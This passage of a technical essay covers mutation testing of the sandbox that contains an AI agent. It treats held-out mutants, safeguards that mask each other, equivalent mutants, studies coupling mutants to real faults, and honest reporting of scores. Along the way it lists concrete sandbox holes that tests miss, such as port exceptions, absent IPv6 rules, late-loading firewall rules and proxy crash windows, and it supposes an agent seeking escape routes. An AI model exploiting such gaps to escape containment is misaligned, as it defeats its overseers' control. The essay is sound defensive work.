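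Two other features of the software had hidden the loss. The repeated events in the tests carried sequence numbers, and a separate guard rejects any event whose number isn't higher than the last one. That guard threw out the repeat before the missing guard could matter. The repeated event also created a message under a fixed ID, so saving it twice leaves only one message. The version with six defects lacked these protections too, so it couldn't reveal the problem.

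They added a twelfth check, in which the repeated event has no sequence number and adds text to an existing message, so that a repeat leaves a visible duplicate. They then froze the suite and recorded its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. After that, they got ten new defects from a critical reader of their manuscript, who knew what the system did and what the checks were called but hadn't seen the test inputs. Defects like these are called *held-out mutants* because they are written by someone who didn't design the tests and are used only after the suite is frozen. The suite detected five of the ten.

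### Finding where two versions first differ

To explain why the five mutants survived, Xu and Tao replayed every test on the correct version and on each mutant. They saved the complete internal state and the visible messages after each step, then noted where the two versions first differed.

Three mutants never differed from the correct version at all:

- One ignored capitalization when comparing the names of chat sessions, but the names in the tests always differed in other ways as well.
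- One let an update with an equal version number overwrite a finished status, but the tests used only lower numbers.
- One let an acknowledgment overwrite newer information, but no test delivered an acknowledgment after the event it acknowledged.

In each case the altered code ran and gave the right answer, so even a perfect oracle would have passed it.

The other two did change the internal state. One stopped recording certain events as received, and the other kept a record of only the latest event. The user would have seen a difference only if an event missing from the records had arrived again later, and no test repeated such an event. Checking the internal records would have caught both, and so would adding a test input that repeated one.

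Xu and Tao then listed seven ways in which test inputs can vary, such as whether a repeat comes immediately or after another event. The existing inputs covered two of them. Before writing new tests, Xu and Tao recorded which survivor they expected each of the five gaps to explain. They then added one input for each gap and reused the conditions from their old checks unchanged. Each of the five survivors failed the check predicted to catch it, and one of the new checks also caught a second survivor. The correct version still passed all seventeen checks. Since the conditions had not changed, the improvement must have come from the inputs.

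They note limits to this result. They wrote all the code themselves, and it behaves identically on every run, unlike a real sandbox. The reader was trying to beat the suite, so five out of ten doesn't estimate the share of ordinary faults it would catch. The final score of ten out of ten isn't a second measurement, because they had worked out the seven variations by studying the same surviving mutants. To catch a mutant that remembers the last two events, for instance, the suite would need to repeat an event after two others.

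The experiment also gives a reason to distrust coverage by category. Xu and Tao had sorted their checks into five families, and each of their own mutants failed only checks in the family they had written it for. The reader's mutants didn't follow this pattern. For example, only a check on how messages from different channels are merged caught one fault in recognizing repeats. A company that points to a probe in every row of its safeguard table has a similar problem, since it chose the rows itself.

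A larger study of ordinary software found no single dominant cause. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, examined 312 cases in 15 Java projects where someone could remove the body of a function without making any test fail:

| What happened | Cases | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| The removal didn't change the program's state | 114 (37%) | A new input |
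| The state changed, but the effect disappeared before it reached the test | 115 (37%) | A test aimed directly at the function |
| The effect reached the test, which didn't check it | 83 (27%) | A new check |

The share of removals that changed the state ranged from none in one project to all in two others. Many of the missed functions return true or false, and the tests often covered only cases with the same result. One equality function, for example, had been tested only on equal objects. Similarly, a probe that requests only listed hosts through a proxy gets the same results whether the proxy enforces the list or forwards everything.

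### Doing the same with a sandbox

The company can compare each surviving mutant with the reference sandbox in this way. At each step of the suite, the tester records:

- which packets the firewall let through or rejected
- what the proxy and the outside host logged
- the exact error each command returned
- which files changed

The firewall rules themselves don't belong in the comparison, because they differ by design in almost every firewall mutant and the tester wants to know whether the difference had any effect.

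Two runs of the same sandbox also differ in harmless ways, such as clock times, process numbers and temporary port numbers. To filter out such differences, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants*, run the original program several times and ignore every value that changes between those runs. Any difference that remains in the mutant is probably an effect of the mutation.

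The comparison can come out in three ways:

1. Nothing differs. The probes never activated the weakness, and the tester needs a new input.
2. Something differs, but no probe checks it. The tester can widen the oracle or add an input that turns the difference into a visible breach.
3. The weakened safeguard no longer stops the attempt, but another safeguard does. The tester needs an attempt that only the weakened safeguard should stop, or a test with the other safeguard switched off.

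If no probe checks a difference, it is sensible to start with the oracle, because the attempt already exists. One extra check often catches several mutants. Du and colleagues needed only 1.1% of their tool's proposed checks to catch every surviving mutant that extra checks could catch.

### When another safeguard hides the loss

Overlapping safeguards improve security but make testing harder. Suppose the company changes its network so that all web traffic leaving a sandbox (ports 80 and 443) passes through the proxy, even if the program tries to connect directly. A direct request to an unlisted website now has to get past both the firewall and the proxy.

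If someone then deletes the firewall rule, the proxy still refuses the request. The outside host receives nothing, so probes 1 and 2 no longer detect the deletion. Mutants 2, 4 and 6, which only those two probes had killed, now survive. The score falls from 13/21 to 10/21, or 48%, even though the company has made its sandbox safer.

Aviation engineers face a similar problem when aircraft software may act on a decision that combines many conditions, because they need to know that each condition works. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 36 conditions there are about 69 billion combinations, which would take almost 22 years to test at a hundred per second. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the alternative, MC/DC, which US aviation guidance then called for in the most critical airborne software.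 MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This generally takes at least one more test than there are conditions, so 36 conditions need about 37 tests.

For a direct request to an unlisted website, the two conditions are whether the firewall rule works and whether the proxy's host list works:

| Row | Firewall rule | Proxy's host list | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
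| 1 | Works | Works | Blocked |
| 2 | Missing | Works | Blocked |
| 3 | Works | Missing | Blocked |
| 4 | Missing | Missing | Gets out |

Rows 3 and 4 differ only in the firewall rule but have different outcomes, which shows that the rule matters. Rows 2 and 4 show the same for the proxy. Row 1 shows nothing about either safeguard, because losing only one of them wouldn't change the result. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025) calls a condition *masked* in such a case.

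Row 1 is the reference sandbox, the only one on which the company normally runs its suite. A mutant with a single weakness corresponds to row 2 or row 3, where the request is also blocked, so the tester needs a mutant with two weaknesses to see the request get out.

The test for the firewall rule takes two runs:

1. Make a copy of the sandbox in which the proxy forwards everything, and run the probe. It should pass, because the firewall still blocks the request.
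2. Delete the firewall rule from that copy as well, and run the probe again. It should fail.

Both runs are necessary because a failure in the copy with both weaknesses doesn't show that the firewall rule could ever block the request. The test for the proxy needs one more run, with the firewall rule missing and the proxy working. For any number of overlapping safeguards, the tester needs one run with all of them off and one with each of them on alone. Three safeguards therefore need four runs, instead of the eight it would take to try every combination.

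A wider oracle can save some of this effort, but only the safeguard that acts first is easy to observe this way. In row 1, the tester can see from the firewall's packet counts that the firewall blocked the request. But the request never reaches the proxy, so the proxy's log can't show what the proxy would have done.

Testing every pair of weaknesses isn't practical. The company's 21 real weaknesses make 210 pairs, which would take more than ten hours at three minutes each, and most pairs combine unrelated weaknesses. The tester should pair weaknesses in safeguards that can stop the same attempt. Besides the firewall and the proxy, these are the read-only mounts and the unprivileged user, which can both stop the agent from changing a system file, and the system-call filter and the unprivileged user, which can both stop it from mounting a filesystem.

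Some safeguards can't be varied separately. Hayhurst and colleagues describe decisions in which the same condition appears twice, so that changing it in one place also changes it in the other. A sandbox has this problem if the firewall and the proxy both read their allowed hosts from one file. A mistake in that file opens both, so the tester should treat the file as one condition and test mistakes in it separately.

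### Did containment hold, or is a safeguard missing?

Mutant 6, which makes an exception for port 80, is a good test of how to count such survivors. On the changed network, all port 80 traffic goes through the proxy, which refuses unlisted hosts, so the exception lets nothing out.

One could argue that mutant 6 is now equivalent, because the sandbox still keeps the agent away from unlisted hosts, as required. Counting the mutant as a survivor would penalize the company for adding a second safeguard. To kill it, a tester would first have to break the proxy, which would create a sandbox nobody intends to use.

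On the other hand, the company may have told its managers or customers that two independent safeguards stand between the agent and the internet. In mutant 6, port 80 has only one, but the test results are the same as if it had both. If each safeguard has a 1% chance of being broken at any time, independently of the other, both are broken 0.01% of the time. With only one safeguard, the chance of a breach is 1%, a hundred times higher.

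People who work in nuclear safety take the stricter view. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, states that having several layers of defense doesn't justify running a plant with one of them missing. Normally all of them must be available while the plant produces power, though fewer may be enough at other times. It also stresses that the layers should be independent, and warns about fires, floods and earthquakes because they can damage several layers at once.

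The stricter view seems right for any sandbox safeguard the company relies on in its claims. An agent that runs for hours can make many attempts to get out, and a second safeguard is only worth having if it works when the first one fails. The company can still report separately whether anything got out. That breach score would leave out mutant 6 and be 10/20, compared with 10/21 for safeguards.

If the company leaves it out, it should record that this decision depends on the proxy. If someone later stopped sending web traffic through the proxy, the firewall exception would become a real hole, even though the firewall itself hadn't changed.

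### Mutants that no test can kill

Some surviving mutants are equivalent to the original, so no probe can kill them. Mutant 8 is easy to recognize as equivalent because its firewall exception is unreachable. Others are much harder to recognize, and no method can recognize them all. As *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) explains, this is because the general problem of deciding whether two programs behave identically is undecidable.

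For any program X, we can write a second program that runs X and then prints "done", and a mutant of that second program that leaves out the printing. If X finishes, the second program and its mutant behave differently. If X runs forever, neither gets past X, so they are equivalent. A tool that could always recognize equivalent mutants could therefore always tell whether a program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no tool can do.

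This rules out a tool that works for every program, but many cases are easy. A simple firewall policy is a finite list of rules about a finite number of possible packet headers, so a program can compare two such policies completely. There is no such guarantee for a proxy that the company wrote in a general programming language.

The tester also has to decide which differences between a mutant and the original program count. In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) called a mutant equivalent if no test could distinguish it through the program's ordinary interfaces, excluding tests based on timing. Timing doesn't count for a sandbox either, because a test may be able to distinguish a dropped packet from a rejected one by timing, but the firewall has blocked both.

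Kushigian and colleagues classified 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects by hand. In the median project, about 3% of all mutants were equivalent. The share among survivors is much higher, because tests can kill only mutants that aren't equivalent. In their example, 5% of the mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80% of all mutants, so a quarter of the survivors are equivalent. An earlier study, *(Un-)Covering Equivalent Mutants* (2010), put the share among undetected mutants at about 45%. The company's share among survivors is lower, at one in nine (11%), but still higher than its share among all valid mutants, which is one in 22 (5%).

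Kushigian and colleagues took an average of five minutes to classify each mutant, and one took more than an hour. The 2010 study reports about 15 minutes per mutant. According to *Cerebro* (2021), early research found that people misjudge about 20% of mutants. At that rate, the company would misjudge one or two of its nine surviving mutants.

A company that only wants better tests can avoid much of this work. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that writes tests automatically and shows engineers only those that kill a mutant. The engineers never have to look at equivalent mutants, although the system may waste computing time on them. Calculating a score would still require the company to decide which mutants to leave out.

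### Why survival is not evidence of equivalence

It is tempting to assume that a mutant is harmless if no test can detect it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, prove that this assumption can make a measurement worthless. They studied automatic checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task properly. To measure a check, they damaged finished work on purpose and computed its false-accept rate:

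damaged items the check accepts / all damaged items.

If someone discards every damaged item that the check accepts, on the grounds that the damage can't have mattered, the rate will be zero however bad the check is, because those are the only items counted in the numerator.

The same happens to a mutation score. If the company called all nine surviving mutants equivalent, its score would rise from 13/21 to 13/13, or 100%. A suite with only probe 1 would also score 100%, because it kills three mutants and the same rule would discard the rest.

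Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that in competent studies, researchers judge equivalence against the specification, not by the result of the test they are measuring. Still, some researchers take shortcuts. *Cerebro* assumed that mutants were equivalent if neither the developers' tests nor automatically generated ones killed them. Inozemtseva and Holmes made a similar assumption in their study of coverage, so the developers' full suite was guaranteed a perfect score. This did less harm there because they were comparing smaller suites with each other, but a perfect score obtained this way would be useless as evidence that the full suite is good.

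The remedy in *Bounded Loops* is to judge whether a change damages a file by looking at the change itself, before running the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues first emptied whole files or replaced their contents with filler. After they repaired the checks, the checks accepted none of 171 files damaged this way. They then froze the checks and tried a new kind of damage, which removed a file's content but kept its structure, for example by leaving a contract's headings with nothing under them. The checks accepted 21 of these 67 files.

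They compared all 21 with the written requirements and found that seven weren't defective. For instance, one requirement is that a program's tests contain no fixed waiting times, and deleting the contents of the tests meets it. Without these seven, there were 14 false accepts out of 60, or 23.3%. They didn't review the 46 files that the checks had rejected. If any of those were also mislabeled, removing them would reduce the total and slightly raise the error rate.

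The company's live checks serve the same purpose. They found a real weakness in eight of the nine survivors, so the company can't call any of those eight equivalent just because its probes passed. The live check on the other survivor, mutant 8, found no weakness, but that wouldn't be enough to prove equivalence, since it might have been a poor check. The order of the firewall rules shows that mutant 8 is equivalent.

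### Repairing the company's suite

The company returns to its original network, where direct web traffic doesn't pass through the proxy, and compares the eight real survivors with the reference sandbox:

| Mutant | Weakness | Why it survived | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | TCP allowed to the company network | Never activated | Connect to the stand-in machine on the company network |
| 7 | Exception for port 8443 | Never activated | Try every port on the outside host |
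| 9 | No IPv6 rules | Never activated | Repeat probes 1, 2 and 13 over IPv6 |
| 10 | Firewall rules load 20 seconds late | Unobserved | Send a packet every second from the moment the container starts |
| 14 | Proxy forwards everything after a crash | Unobserved | Crash the filter, then ask for an unlisted host |
| 15 | System directory writable | Hidden by the unprivileged user | Write to the cache folder, and check the reason for refusals |
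| 20 | No system-call filter | Hidden by the unprivileged user | Try a forbidden call that an ordinary account can make |
| 21 | No filter on install scripts | Hidden by the unprivileged user | Try the same call from an install script |

Mutants 5, 7 and 9 never behaved differently from the reference while the suite ran. The nine pairwise tests for outbound traffic include TCP to the company network and several attempts over IPv6, so they would have activated mutants 5 and 9. They could still miss mutant 7 because they don't vary the port.

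The comparison did find a difference in mutant 10. A program in the container contacts its maker's server for updates as soon as the container starts. The reference firewall rejects this connection, but the mutant let it through, and only the outer firewall stopped and logged it. The suite missed this because its first probe ran half a minute after the start, when the rules were already in place. The company could add the outer firewall's log to the oracle, but a new probe is more reliable because the log would show a difference only if some program happened to use the network during those 20 seconds.

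The logs for mutant 14 show a real fault in the proxy. Its filter crashes shortly after probe 4 requests the package registry, and restarts a few seconds later. During those seconds, the reference proxy refuses all requests, while the mutant forwards them all. No probe requested an unlisted host during that time, so the difference had no visible result. The company should fix the crash and shouldn't rely on it for testing, because mutant 14 would never have been activated if the filter had kept running.

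In mutants 15 and 20, the agent's ordinary account prevents what the probe attempts, but only mutant 15 changes the resulting error. On Linux, an attempt to create a file on a read-only mount normally fails with the error "read-only file system". In mutant 15, the error changed to "permission denied", because the account was now the only obstacle. Probe 5 accepted any refusal, so a stricter oracle would have been enough to kill this mutant. A stricter oracle would not help probe 10, because its results on mutant 20 and on the reference are identical. The company's filter rejects a mount with the error "operation not permitted", and the kernel gives the same error when an account lacks the privilege.

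The simplest way to catch each mutant is to add a probe that only the weakened safeguard should stop. Any account can write to the cache folder in the system directory, so only the read-only mount protects it. Ordinary accounts can also use the kernel's key store, and only the company's filter should block that. The new probes run in the normal sandbox, with nothing switched off.

The company should also run probe 10 in a disposable copy where the account has permission to mount filesystems, once with the filter and once without it. This tests whether the filter would work if someone later gave the account more privileges, which is when the company would need it most.

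Mutant 21 survived for two reasons. Probe 10 runs from the agent's shell, where the filter is still active, so it never reached the weakness. Moving the probe to an install script wouldn't have helped either, because the script runs under the same ordinary account. To detect the mutant, the tester has to change both the process the probe runs from and the system call it makes. A tester who stopped at the first reason would have added a probe that also missed the mutant.

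It is also easy to repair a test so narrowly that it catches only the mutant that prompted the repair. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that a check on instruction manuals accepted headings with nothing under them. They fixed that check but overlooked three others with nearly the same flaw, which they found later using mutants. Similarly, a probe of port 8443 alone would kill mutant 7 but miss the same exception at port 9443. The company has no reason to test just one port, because trying all 65,535 on one outside host takes about a minute at a thousand attempts per second.

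After checking that the new probes pass on the reference sandbox, the tester runs the suite on all the mutants again. The suite now kills 21 out of 21. Like Xu and Tao's ten out of ten, this score confirms that the diagnoses were right, but the company had already seen these mutants when it wrote the new probes. The company needs held-out mutants to find out how well the repaired suite detects other weaknesses.

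## What a mutation score says about real weaknesses

The company's repaired suite kills all 21 mutants, but the company made those mutants itself. It wants the suite to catch the mistakes its engineers will make next year or have already made without noticing. The score is useful only if a suite that catches deliberate weaknesses also tends to catch accidental ones.

### Two assumptions behind mutation testing

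A tester who makes small changes one at a time leaves out large mistakes and combinations of mistakes. Two assumptions justify this.

The first is that real faults are mostly small. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues argue in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or "close" to correct. Software engineers call this the *competent programmer hypothesis*. If it holds, small changes to a correct program should look much like real faults.

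The second is the *coupling effect*. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests that uncover simple errors are in many cases also good at uncovering much more complex ones. If the coupling effect holds, the tester can skip nearly all of the 1,330 possible groups of three among the company's 21 real weaknesses.

In a sandbox, the first assumption is reasonable for slips, because a forgotten firewall exception is a single line and a writable mount may be a single word. It is much less reasonable for mistakes in the plan, such as the file-reading tool outside the sandbox in Hickey's project and the allowed host through which data left Anthropic's desktop agent. Small changes to a reference sandbox won't reveal weaknesses like these, because the reference sandbox already has them.

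The coupling effect should hold better for sandboxes than for most programs, as long as each weakness only allows more actions. Suppose probe 2 reaches an outside host because of an exception for port 80. If someone also makes a directory writable or adds a second exception, the probe still reaches the host and therefore fails. A suite that detects a weakness on its own will therefore also detect it when there are others. Faults in an ordinary program can cancel each other's effects, but in a sandbox this happens only if one of them blocks something, such as a network failure that stops probe 2 from reaching any host.

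But the coupling effect doesn't help when two safeguards overlap, because a hole in only one of them lets nothing out. A tester who counts only breaches has no reason to write a probe for a hole in one safeguard, so the suite may miss the breach that occurs when both have holes.

Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, acknowledge that relying on the coupling effect means ignoring subtle faults caused by several faults interacting. They cite some evidence that such interactions are rare. That is reassuring when faults combine by accident, but an agent trying to escape would look for the rare combination. It could also combine actions that the sandbox permits individually, in which case there may be no faulty setting to find.

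### Comparing mutants with real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues checked the coupling effect against faults that developers had made. They searched the records of five open-source Java programs for changes marked as bug fixes and found 1,179 candidates. They kept the 357 faults they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes.

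A fault counted as coupled to mutants if the developers' tests killed more mutants with the test that reveals the fault than without it. By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled, though often only loosely. When the added test didn't run any new code, it killed two more mutants on average, and in 40% of these cases it killed no additional ones.

The other 95 faults are more informative for a tester who has to choose mutation operators. Just and colleagues examined each one and concluded that stronger versions of existing operators would have matched 25 of them and new operators another 7. For the remaining 63 faults, 17% of the total, they saw no obvious operator that would work. Most of the 63 have a rough counterpart in a sandbox:

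| Fault in the program | Number | Possible counterpart in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or oversimplified algorithm | 37 | A tool runs outside the sandbox by design |
| Extra code that should be deleted | 7 | A forgotten firewall exception |
| A similar function called by mistake | 5 | The proxy loads the test team's host list |
| A check missing in one place | 4 | No system-call filter on install scripts |
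| Errors in numerical calculation | 4 | None obvious |
| A library used against its rules | 3 | A setting that means something else in this firewall |
| One particular wrong value | 3 | An exception for a single port |

The company's list of mutants does better here than the usual mutation operators for code, which rarely add anything. It includes extra firewall exceptions and a filter missing on one kind of process, but it has no mutants for the first row, which is by far the largest group.

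The experiment shows only that tests for real faults tend to kill additional mutants. Testers rely on the reverse, that tests written to kill mutants will find real faults. This doesn't follow from the experiment, because a test can kill a coupled mutant without revealing the fault.

Just and colleagues addressed this question more directly, using 35,141 automatically generated test suites. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect the real fault, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. In four of the five programs, it was significantly stronger than the correlation between code coverage and fault detection.

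### The effect of suite size

As with coverage, suite size alone could produce such a correlation. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 suites of random sizes, then 10,000 of each fixed size. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when sizes were mixed, but between about 0.05 and 0.20 among suites of the same size.

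These low figures probably exaggerate the problem, since Chen and colleagues showed that a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome can't get near 1. Papadakis and colleagues also made a more practical comparison, between the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores and random suites of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites improved the detection of Java faults by 11% on average and of C faults by 46%. For the top quarter of suites, the improvements were 8% and 18%. For 93 of the Java faults and 9 of the C faults, they found no significant improvement.

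So a company shouldn't read much into a rise in mutation score from 62% to 65%. The benefit of a higher score seems to come mostly near the top of the scale, when a suite has killed almost all the mutants that a suite of its size can kill.

A further measurement helps to explain the weak correlations. To compare a mutant with a real fault, researchers often use the Ochiai coefficient:

tests that fail on both / √(tests that fail on the mutant × tests that fail on the fault).

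If 9 tests fail on the mutant, 4 fail on the real fault and 3 fail on both, the coefficient is 3/√36, or 0.5. It is 1 if exactly the same tests fail on both. For half of the real faults, Papadakis and colleagues found at least one mutant with a coefficient of 0.9 or more. But fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real fault. A suite could therefore kill 95% of the mutants and still miss the few that resemble the real fault.

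### Do mutants resemble security vulnerabilities?

Sandbox weaknesses are security faults, which may differ from ordinary bugs. In *On the Coupling between Vulnerabilities and LLM-generated Mutants*, Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2024) studied 45 published vulnerabilities in Java programs, each with a fix and tests that fail on the vulnerable version. They used CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code, to make mutants of the fixed versions. A mutant is *strongly coupled* to a vulnerability if it fails the same tests with the same error messages.

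They found strongly coupled mutants for 32 of the 45 vulnerabilities. In one case, the fix was a check that rejects web addresses pointing outside a permitted directory. The mutant made this check examine the wrong text, so it no longer rejected dangerous addresses. A firewall rule that checks the wrong field would be a similar mistake. The vulnerabilities belonged to 15 known types, and only improper authentication, which had a single example, lacked a coupled mutant.

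Matching mutants were again scarce, at 1.17% of all the mutants that a test could kill. About 65% had no connection with the vulnerability. The result also depends on the definition of a match. In the earlier paper *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants*, Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) required a mutant to fail exactly the same tests as the vulnerability, and found matches for only 25 of the 45 vulnerabilities.

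Görz and colleagues examined the patches for 100 recent vulnerabilities. They use mutants to compare *fuzzers*, programs that look for faults by feeding other programs unusual input. In 71 cases, one of their mutation operators could bring the vulnerability back. This count includes mutants that also break the program for legitimate input, which makes them easier to catch than the original vulnerability. Some of the operators were based on security faults, which should have raised the count.

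### Mutants written by language models

Language models can write mutants that no fixed rule would produce. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared mutants written by language models with those from older, rule-based tools on 851 real Java bugs. The tests that revealed a bug also caught the language models' mutants for 76% of the bugs, compared with 44% for the rule-based mutants. The best language model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 91%, and the best rule-based tool, Major, reached 67%.

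DeepSeek-V3's mutants also resembled the bugs more closely, with an average Ochiai coefficient of 0.60, compared with 0.36 for Major's. But about 22% of them didn't compile, compared with 3% of Major's. Newer models presumably make fewer such errors, but a company that has a model write sandbox mutants should still expect some that don't start and some that change nothing.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, a 2026 paper on the same technique, argues that only mutants resembling real bugs can give meaningful insight into a test suite. If so, the choice of tool matters a lot, because different mutants can give the same tests very different scores. Mutation scores ranged from 51% to 79% across the methods that Wang and colleagues compared. They warn that these scores don't measure a method's quality, since a score may be high because the mutants are easy to detect.

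All these experiments used program code, mostly Java. None measured whether mutants of an agent sandbox resemble the weaknesses of real ones. The company therefore can't apply figures such as 73% or 76% to its own score, and it needs another way to check that its mutants are realistic.

### Bringing back past faults

One such check is to reintroduce weaknesses that have already occurred and see whether the suite detects them. These weaknesses can come from the company's own incident records, published advisories about products it uses, or other companies' reports.

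A good candidate is a fault in Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, a tool that restricts the files and network a program can use. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network limit if the policy listed no allowed domains. Programs in the sandbox might then be able to send requests outside. CIRCL's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), a copy of the developers' advisory, gives the same cause. Both rate the severity as low, but the fault might be more serious for a company that relied on this limit to keep an agent offline.

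An empty list is the strictest policy a user can write, so the fault affected the people who had asked for the most protection. The fault closely resembles the company's mutant 12, in which the proxy treats an empty host list as "no limit". This is some evidence that mutant 12 is realistic, but it isn't independent evidence if whoever wrote the mutation operator had read the advisory.

If the company used sandbox-runtime, it could replay the fault as follows:

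1. Install a version with the fault on a disposable machine, behind the outer firewall, with a policy that lists no allowed domains.
2. Confirm with a separate check that a request gets out to the stand-in host.
3. Run the suite, which should fail.
4. Install version 0.0.16 with the same policy and run the suite again. It should now pass.

The expected results have to match the policy. Probe 4 requests the package registry and normally has to succeed, but with an empty list the sandbox should refuse it. If the tester forgot to change the expected result, probe 4 would fail on the fixed version even though the sandbox had correctly refused the request. A suite should also run with more than one policy. The company's usual policy allows a few hosts, so no probe run under it would activate this fault.

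Replays take more work than mutants because two versions of a product usually differ in more than the fix. Just and colleagues reproduced 437 faults but had to discard 80 because they couldn't separate the fix from other changes. Copying the mistake into the current version may be easier, if the company has access to the code or can imitate the mistake with a setting.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov raise a reasonable objection to replays, which they left out of their comparison of five sandboxes. They argue that a replay tests one particular attack, not a class of faults, and that many products would pass trivially because their design lacks the part that was faulty. A sandbox without a proxy, for instance, will pass any replay of a proxy fault.

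The second point matters less for checking a test suite, because the tester puts the fault in and confirms that it is live. The first point still applies in full, because a suite that detects an empty host list may miss a list file that is absent, unreadable by the proxy, or contains only a comment. The remedy is to treat the past fault as one member of a class and make mutants for the others. Here the class is "the proxy ends up with no usable list", and the proxy should always refuse everything.

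Past faults are also a biased sample, because they include only those that someone noticed. If the company's tests found most of the faults in its records, the same tests will do well when it replays them. Görz and colleagues argue that basing mutants on past fixes similarly biases the assessment toward old problems and gives less weight to unknown ones. They doubt that anyone could have predicted Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, from earlier faults. Replays are therefore best used as a minimum requirement. A suite that misses a weakness the company has already had is inadequate, but catching every past weakness doesn't show that it will catch new ones.

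### How a score becomes misleading

People usually spoil a mutation score by improving the tests until they kill every mutant and then reporting the result as a measurement. The company got its 21 out of 21 this way, and a suite with a separate narrow probe for each surviving mutant would have scored the same.

*Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes a system in which language models take turns strengthening the tests and the mutants. The system found more real defects than earlier methods, so this is a good way to improve a suite. But by the end, the tests and mutants have adapted to each other, so an outsider can't use the final score to judge how the suite would do against mutants from another source.

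A score is also unreliable if the same person writes the tests and the mutants, even in good faith. Someone who didn't think of IPv6 when writing the tests probably won't think of it when writing the mutants, so the suite will get a good score even though it doesn't cover IPv6.

Mutants written by someone who has read the tests cause the opposite problem. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) compared language models that wrote mutants with and without seeing the existing tests. Seeing the tests raised the rate of verified faults by up to seven times. Such mutants are excellent for finding gaps, but even a fairly good suite scores low against them, because the model can aim at whatever the tests leave out. Xu and Tao's five out of ten was this kind of score, since their critical reader was trying to beat the suite.

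A fair measurement needs held-out mutants from someone who knows what the sandbox should prevent but hasn't seen the probes or the earlier mutants.

### Eight out of ten held-out mutants

The company asks an engineer from another team to write ten weaknesses on this basis. Live checks confirm that all ten are real. The repaired suite kills eight of them and misses two:

- The proxy's list contains an extra host that someone added for a demonstration. Probe 3 asks for only one unlisted host, and it isn't this one.
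- A variable named "BUILD_CFG" contains a key for a cloud service. Probe 11 searches for names like "API_KEY", and probe 12 tests only the code host.

The "Not tried" column of the company's safeguard table already listed both gaps. The company had repaired the suite by working through its surviving mutants, none of which involved either gap.

Eight out of ten is 80%, but ten is a small number. Statisticians express the uncertainty with a confidence interval. The simplest formula gives 80% plus or minus 25 percentage points, or 55% to 105%, which can't be right because no suite can kill more than all the mutants. The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem. For a proportion p among n mutants, its limits are

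[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, this is

(0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384,

or 49% to 94%. The result is compatible with a suite that misses half of such weaknesses and with one that misses hardly any. With 80 kills out of 100, the interval would be 71% to 87%.

Even this wide interval assumes that the ten mutants are a random sample from some defined population. If they were, about 95% of the intervals computed over many repetitions of the procedure would contain the suite's true kill rate for that population. The engineer instead used the first ten weaknesses that came to mind, and another engineer might have thought of ten harder ones. The formula doesn't account for how the mutants were chosen. For the company's 21 out of 21, it gives 85% to 100%, although the company had written probes specifically to kill those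 mutants.

The mutants may also be too similar. If five of the ten were firewall exceptions for different ports, the probe that tries every port would kill all five, and the ten mutants would represent only about six different kinds of weakness.

The company could define a population of mutants and sample from it. For a firewall with forty rules of six fields each, it could list the 240 mutants that change one field, remove any that are invalid or equivalent, and pick ten of the rest at random. An interval based on those ten would be valid, but only for the mutants on that list. It wouldn't cover a missing IPv6 list or a tool outside the sandbox, and it would treat every mutant as equally likely, although some real mistakes are more likely than others.

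An agent that is trying to get out doesn't choose at random either. If the sandbox has one hole that the suite misses, the suite's ability to catch eight other kinds makes little difference to the company. The two surviving mutants are therefore more useful than the percentage. The company should add probes for both, and the ten mutants then become part of its ordinary set. The held-out result remains eight out of ten, and a new measurement requires new mutants.

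### What a report can claim

A mutation result belongs in a report together with the sandbox version, the origin of the mutants and the list of survivors. The company's results support the statements on the left but not those on the right:

| Defensible | Not defensible |
|---|---|
| "All tests passed on the reference sandbox, in the configuration attached." | "The sandbox is secure." |
| "The suite detected 8 of 10 weaknesses written by an engineer who had not seen the tests." | "The suite detects 80% of weaknesses." |
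| "It missed an extra host on the proxy's list and a key in a variable with an unusual name. We have since added probes for both." | "The suite detects all ten held-out weaknesses." |
| "The suite detects all 21 weaknesses that we used to improve it." | "The suite has a mutation score of 100%." |
| "The suite detects a proxy that treats an empty host list as no limit." | "The suite detects mistakes in the proxy's policy." |

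The mutation score doesn't measure how often real sandboxes have weaknesses, so it can't show that the sandbox has only a 20% chance of being weak. Writers may prefer the statements on the right because they are shorter, but a reader could easily take the second one to mean this.

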